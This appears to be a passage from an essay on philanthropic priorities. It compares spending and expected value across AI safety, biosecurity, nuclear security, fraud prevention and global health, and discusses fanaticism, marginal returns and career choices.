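Private donors give far less to nuclear security than governments, which spend billions on it. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* records $100 million in grants from 2015 to 2020 and a final $30 million from 2021 to 2023. Toma (2022) expected the foundation's departure to leave a gap of about $5 million a year and called nuclear security "highly neglected", which can be true of independent research despite the government spending. Some of the remaining private money is for preventing nuclear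 war rather than for nuclear security, including the grants in the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026).

Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to countering biological threats in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 7% of its $34 million to biosecurity in 2025 and 86% to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. There seems to be no reliable total for what governments and laboratories spend on keeping dangerous pathogens from people who would misuse them, or for how many people do this work.

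The benchmark is GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) says the organisation directed $427 million to such work in the year to January 2026. GiveWell expects to direct nearly $1 billion or more in 2026.

| Work | Latest spending | People |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | No good figure | No good figure |
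| Alignment research | Part of about $1.85 billion in AI safety grants expected for 2026 | About 1,000, including work on control |
| Protecting nuclear material | $853 million for two American programmes, 2026 fiscal year | No separate figure |
| Protecting biological material | Over $150 million from Coefficient Giving so far in 2026, for all its biosecurity work | No good figure |
| Global health | $427 million directed by GiveWell, year to January 2026 | No comparable figure |

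These sums are a poor basis for ranking the rows. Biosecurity looks the most neglected mainly because the table leaves out government spending, and GiveWell's figure is a small part of what the world spends on health.

### What $1 million has to achieve

GiveWell expects the programmes it funded that year to save about 86,000 lives. Dividing $427 million by 86,000 gives about $5,000 per life. The cost per life for its life-saving grants is probably lower, because the $427 million also paid for programmes with other aims, such as raising incomes, whose effects on deaths GiveWell did not count.

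At $5,000 per life, $1 million spent on global health saves 200 people. Suppose a very effective safeguard against fraud prevents $10 of losses for every dollar spent, so $1 million prevents $10 million of losses. A donor who preferred the safeguard to global health would have to think that preventing the theft of $50,000 is better than saving a life, and few people would agree.

Work on biological weapons has a better chance. If an outbreak would kill 10 million people, a $1 million grant that lowered its probability by 0.002 percentage points would save 200 lives in expectation. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, so the grant would have to remove 1/150 of one year's risk. That is ambitious but not absurd, and if the benefit lasted ten years, a tenth of that reduction each year would be enough. If the outbreak would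 kill only 100,000 people, saving 200 lives would mean removing two-thirds of the year's risk, which is hard to believe of any $1 million grant.

### Fraud against a nuclear attack

Fraud and nuclear terrorism can be compared in dollars. If AI caused a fifth of the $15.9 billion in fraud losses that Americans reported in 2025, that would be about $3.2 billion a year. If AI raised the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack by a tenth of a percentage point, and the attack did the $4 trillion of damage that Bunn assumes, the expected loss would be $4 billion a year, slightly more than the loss from fraud.

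Nobody has measured either assumption, and a small change to either reverses the result. Fraud would be the larger loss if AI caused 26% of the fraud, or if AI caused a fifth of it but raised the chance of an attack by only 0.07 percentage points. The table shows how much AI would have to raise the chance of an attack for the two losses to be equal.

| AI's share of reported fraud | Loss per year | Equal to a rise in the yearly chance of attack of |
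|---|---|---|
| 1% | $159 million | 0.004 percentage points |
| 4% | $636 million | 0.016 percentage points |
| 20% | $3.2 billion | 0.08 percentage points |
| 50% | $8 billion | 0.2 percentage points |

The 4% row is close to the share of losses reported to the FBI in complaints that mention AI, but the share that AI caused may be much higher or lower.

Estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism differ much more than this. If AI raised the success rate of thefts with an insider's help from 30% to 40%, the added loss would be roughly $20 billion a year on Bunn's figures but only about $360,000 on Mueller's. The higher figure is more than all the reported fraud, while AI would need to cause only about 0.002% of that fraud to match the lower one.

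The comparison also understates losses from fraud, because it counts only those that Americans reported, while the attack could happen anywhere. The FTC's highest estimate for 2024 includes unreported fraud, and a fifth of it is $39 billion. That is equivalent to a rise of about one percentage point in the yearly chance of an attack.

Tractability can also reverse the ranking. Suppose that $10 million spent on fraud would prevent 1% of the fraud caused by AI, while the same amount spent on nuclear risk would remove only 0.1% of the added risk of an attack. Under the original assumptions, the fraud work would prevent $32 million of losses a year, eight times the $4 million prevented by the nuclear work.

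### What the sum leaves out

Deaths and distress are hard to express in dollars. Bunn meant his $4 trillion to cover the immediate destruction and at least part of the economic and political effects, but he says it is difficult to put a price on all of them. If an attack killed 100,000 people, raising its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points would add 100 expected deaths a year. Fraud rarely kills its victims directly, but someone who loses a pension may live in fear and shame for years, which the $15.9 billion doesn't include.

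The sum also leaves out who bears the loss. A theft of $50 from each of 2,000 people counts the same as a theft of $100,000 from one person, though that person may lose their home. A nuclear attack would also hurt poor people far from the attack itself. Bunn quotes a warning by Kofi Annan, then head of the United Nations, that an attack would push "tens of millions of people into dire poverty" and cause a second death toll in developing countries.

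Fraud mostly transfers money from victims to criminals, while a bomb destroys things. If an economist counted the criminal's gain as equal to the victim's loss, the theft itself would cost society nothing. The remaining loss would consist of things like the victim's distress, the criminal's wasted labour and the cost of security checks. If these came to 30 cents per dollar stolen, the $3.2 billion would count as less than $1 billion, and AI would need to raise the chance of an attack by only 0.024 percentage points to match it. Most people would reject part of this reasoning because they see no value in a fraudster's gain. Some of the money also funds further harm, such as the forced labour of trafficked people.

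Finally, deaths from an attack are irreversible, whereas a bank can repay a fraud victim. Over ten years, the assumed fraud would cost about $32 billion with near certainty, while the added risk of an attack would amount to a 1% chance of losing $4 trillion and a 99% chance of losing nothing. People often pay more than the expected loss to insure against a disaster, so a government might reasonably do the same. Both points favour preventing the attack, but they don't resolve the uncertainty about the 1% estimate.

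### Present people and future generations

Moral views can change the ranking even when people agree on all the facts. Take three ways of spending $1 million. A global health programme saves 200 lives. A biosecurity grant reduces the chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by 1 in 100,000. An alignment grant reduces the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100 million. Suppose also that 8 billion people are alive and that a trillion more will live if humanity survives. (Everything except the first figure is invented.)

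| Use of $1 million | Expected lives, counting only present people | Expected lives, counting future people equally |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 200 | 200 |
| Biosecurity | 100 | 100 |
| Alignment | 80 | about 10,000 |

Someone who counts only people alive today would choose global health, while someone who gives future people equal weight would choose alignment by a huge margin.

Misuse moves up the second person's list only if it could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. If one such pandemic in 1,000 led to extinction, the biosecurity grant would also reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million, and would do about as much good as the alignment grant. The dispute over whether a pandemic could kill everyone therefore matters a lot to people who care about the far future. Fraud ranks low on either view, unless it raises the chance of something much worse.

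People who don't care about future generations can still rank AI risks first. If the alignment grant reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in a million, it would save 8,000 present lives in expectation, far more than a global health grant would. Others may care about future people but doubt that anyone can tell which grants help them. If a grant is as likely to raise the risk of extinction as to lower it, counting a trillion future lives does not move it up the ranking.

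### The objection to tiny probabilities

Many people distrust an argument in which a 1 in 100 million chance outweighs 200 lives. Philosophers illustrate this worry with a story called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a vast number of lives. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability you give his story, he can promise enough lives to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. The name refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness is a good reason to believe in God. Philosophers call a view fanatical if it implies that a large enough prize, however unlikely, is always better than a modest good that is certain.

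One reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. This avoids the mugger's demand but can mislead when many small risks add up. Suppose 1,000 laboratories could install better locks, and the locks at each one would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10 million. Someone who considered each laboratory separately would ignore them all, though together the locks would reduce the chance by one in 10,000.

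One could also limit how much any outcome can matter. The mugger then cannot keep raising the value of his offer, because after some point extra lives add almost nothing. But the limit also means that when the stakes are already enormous, doubling a disaster's death toll hardly matters, which seems wrong too.

Others accept expected value reasoning but question the probability. A mugger who promises to save a trillion people is less believable than one who promises to save ten, so the probability that he is telling the truth may fall faster than the number of people rises. The same suspicion is reasonable towards a charity that claims enormous benefits without evidence. But doubting a particular claim takes an argument about that claim. A danger isn't less likely merely because it would be terrible, and nuclear weapons were built even though they would have sounded incredible in 1900.

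Some philosophers accept fanaticism because rejecting it also has strange consequences. A 99% chance of saving ten people seems better than saving one person for certain. If each further trade also multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten, then after 2,000 trades the chance is about one in 540 million and the number of lives is a 1 followed by 2,000 zeros. Anyone who still prefers to save the one person for certain has to reject one of the trades, or explain why 2,000 improvements in a row make things worse.

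Most estimates of the risk of misuse are far too high for this debate to matter. A 0.3% chance of a large outbreak in one year is an ordinary risk, and people wear seat belts to guard against much smaller ones. Governments routinely prepare even for a 1% chance of nuclear terrorism per decade, which Bunn treats as a low estimate.

Mueller's probability of one in a million is much smaller, but the stakes in that case are not vast. The expected loss is only about $2 million a year, so an ordinary expected-value calculation is enough to rule out spending much. The objection matters only when the stakes are large enough to outweigh the tiny probability, as with the trillion future people.

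The chance that a particular grant prevents a catastrophe is much smaller than the chance of the catastrophe itself. A $1,000 donation to the biosecurity grant in the table would have about a one in 100 million chance of preventing one. The donation still isn't a Pascal's mugging, because it is part of a larger effort that might noticeably reduce the risk, just as one vote is part of an election. The Pascal's mugging objection would be much stronger if the whole effort had only a one in 100 million chance of helping.

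80,000 Hours mentions two cases in which scientists took remote dangers seriously. In 1942, researchers working on the atomic bomb considered whether a test could ignite the atmosphere. Decades later, another group examined whether collisions in the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator, might create something that would destroy the Earth, and found no basis for any threat. A few months of calculation by a few scientists is easy to justify when so much is at stake, but cancelling the collider would have required a much higher probability of disaster.

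### Worth doing and worth putting first

It is much easier to justify doing some work on a problem than to justify putting it first. *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)* agrees with Mueller that nuclear terrorism is quite unlikely, but suggests that nuclear security may still offer some very cost-effective opportunities, though finding them might take a lot of expertise. A lock that costs $1,000 and prevents $5,000 of expected damage is worth buying even if burglary is one of your smaller problems. Likewise, the British rule on repaying fraud victims can be a good policy without being the best use of money in the world.

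The best use of the next dollar may also differ from the best use of a whole budget. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first $100 million spent on alignment does 10 units of good, the second 6 and the third 3, while the same amounts for biosecurity do 7, 4 and 2. Someone dividing $300 million from scratch should give $200 million to alignment and $100 million to biosecurity. But if alignment already has $200 million and biosecurity has nothing, the next $100 million should go to biosecurity, even though alignment deserves the larger share overall.

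The best use of additional money can therefore change quickly as other people spend. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites a rough estimate that between $37 billion and $100 billion a year in new charitable money could become available across all causes. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, it would double the AI safety spending expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more to organisations now than in two years because they need time to hire and plan. Needs can also grow suddenly. After cuts to foreign aid in 2025, GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million to deal with urgent gaps in health programmes.

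Sometimes adding a resource other than money would help most. Coefficient Giving says its work is limited mainly by a shortage of staff time. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, claims that a new employee there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. The post was written to attract applicants, so its claim calls for some caution. If it is right, a good grantmaker is worth far more to the field than a donation the size of their salary.

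### How the answer depends on who is asking

A government can pursue several causes at once. It has a duty to protect its citizens from crime, and can do so with laws that cost it very little, such as making banks repay victims or requiring suppliers to screen DNA orders. It is also the only body that can guard nuclear material on a large scale. Misuse is clearly a priority for a government, but much of the work belongs to police, regulators and nuclear agencies and isn't AI safety work. A government also has good reason to require developers to test their models and pay for safeguards, because they won't always choose to.

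An AI developer is in a different position from a donor because its own product may cause the harm. A factory owner who poisons a river can't excuse it by pointing out that malaria nets save more lives per dollar. Similarly, a developer should pay for reasonable safeguards even if a donor would have higher priorities. It can also do things that outsiders can't, such as monitoring accounts. But the developer's duty to pay for this work doesn't mean that charities should fund it.

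Donors can look for work that others neglect. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong case for funding global health, where the evidence is better, unless they find an AI or biosecurity grant that would save lives for less than about $5,000 each. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would probably look first at alignment and at biological threats that might cause extinction. Fraud is a weak choice for either donor, because banks and developers can afford to prevent it and already have reason to. A foundation with $1 billion also has to consider how quickly returns fall as it spends, while someone giving $1,000 only needs to ask which organisation would make the best use of an extra $1,000.

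For a person choosing a career, skill and motivation can matter more than the ranking. Suppose an average worker does twice as much good in alignment as in preventing bank fraud. A fraud investigator who is five times as effective as her average colleague, but would be an average alignment researcher, does two and a half times as much good by staying where she is. For the same reason, biosecurity may be the better choice for a biologist, even if alignment is more important overall.

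Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. But a field short of people may still not have a job for every applicant. In mid-October 2026, a month after Coefficient Giving said it was hiring aggressively, its careers page listed no open roles.
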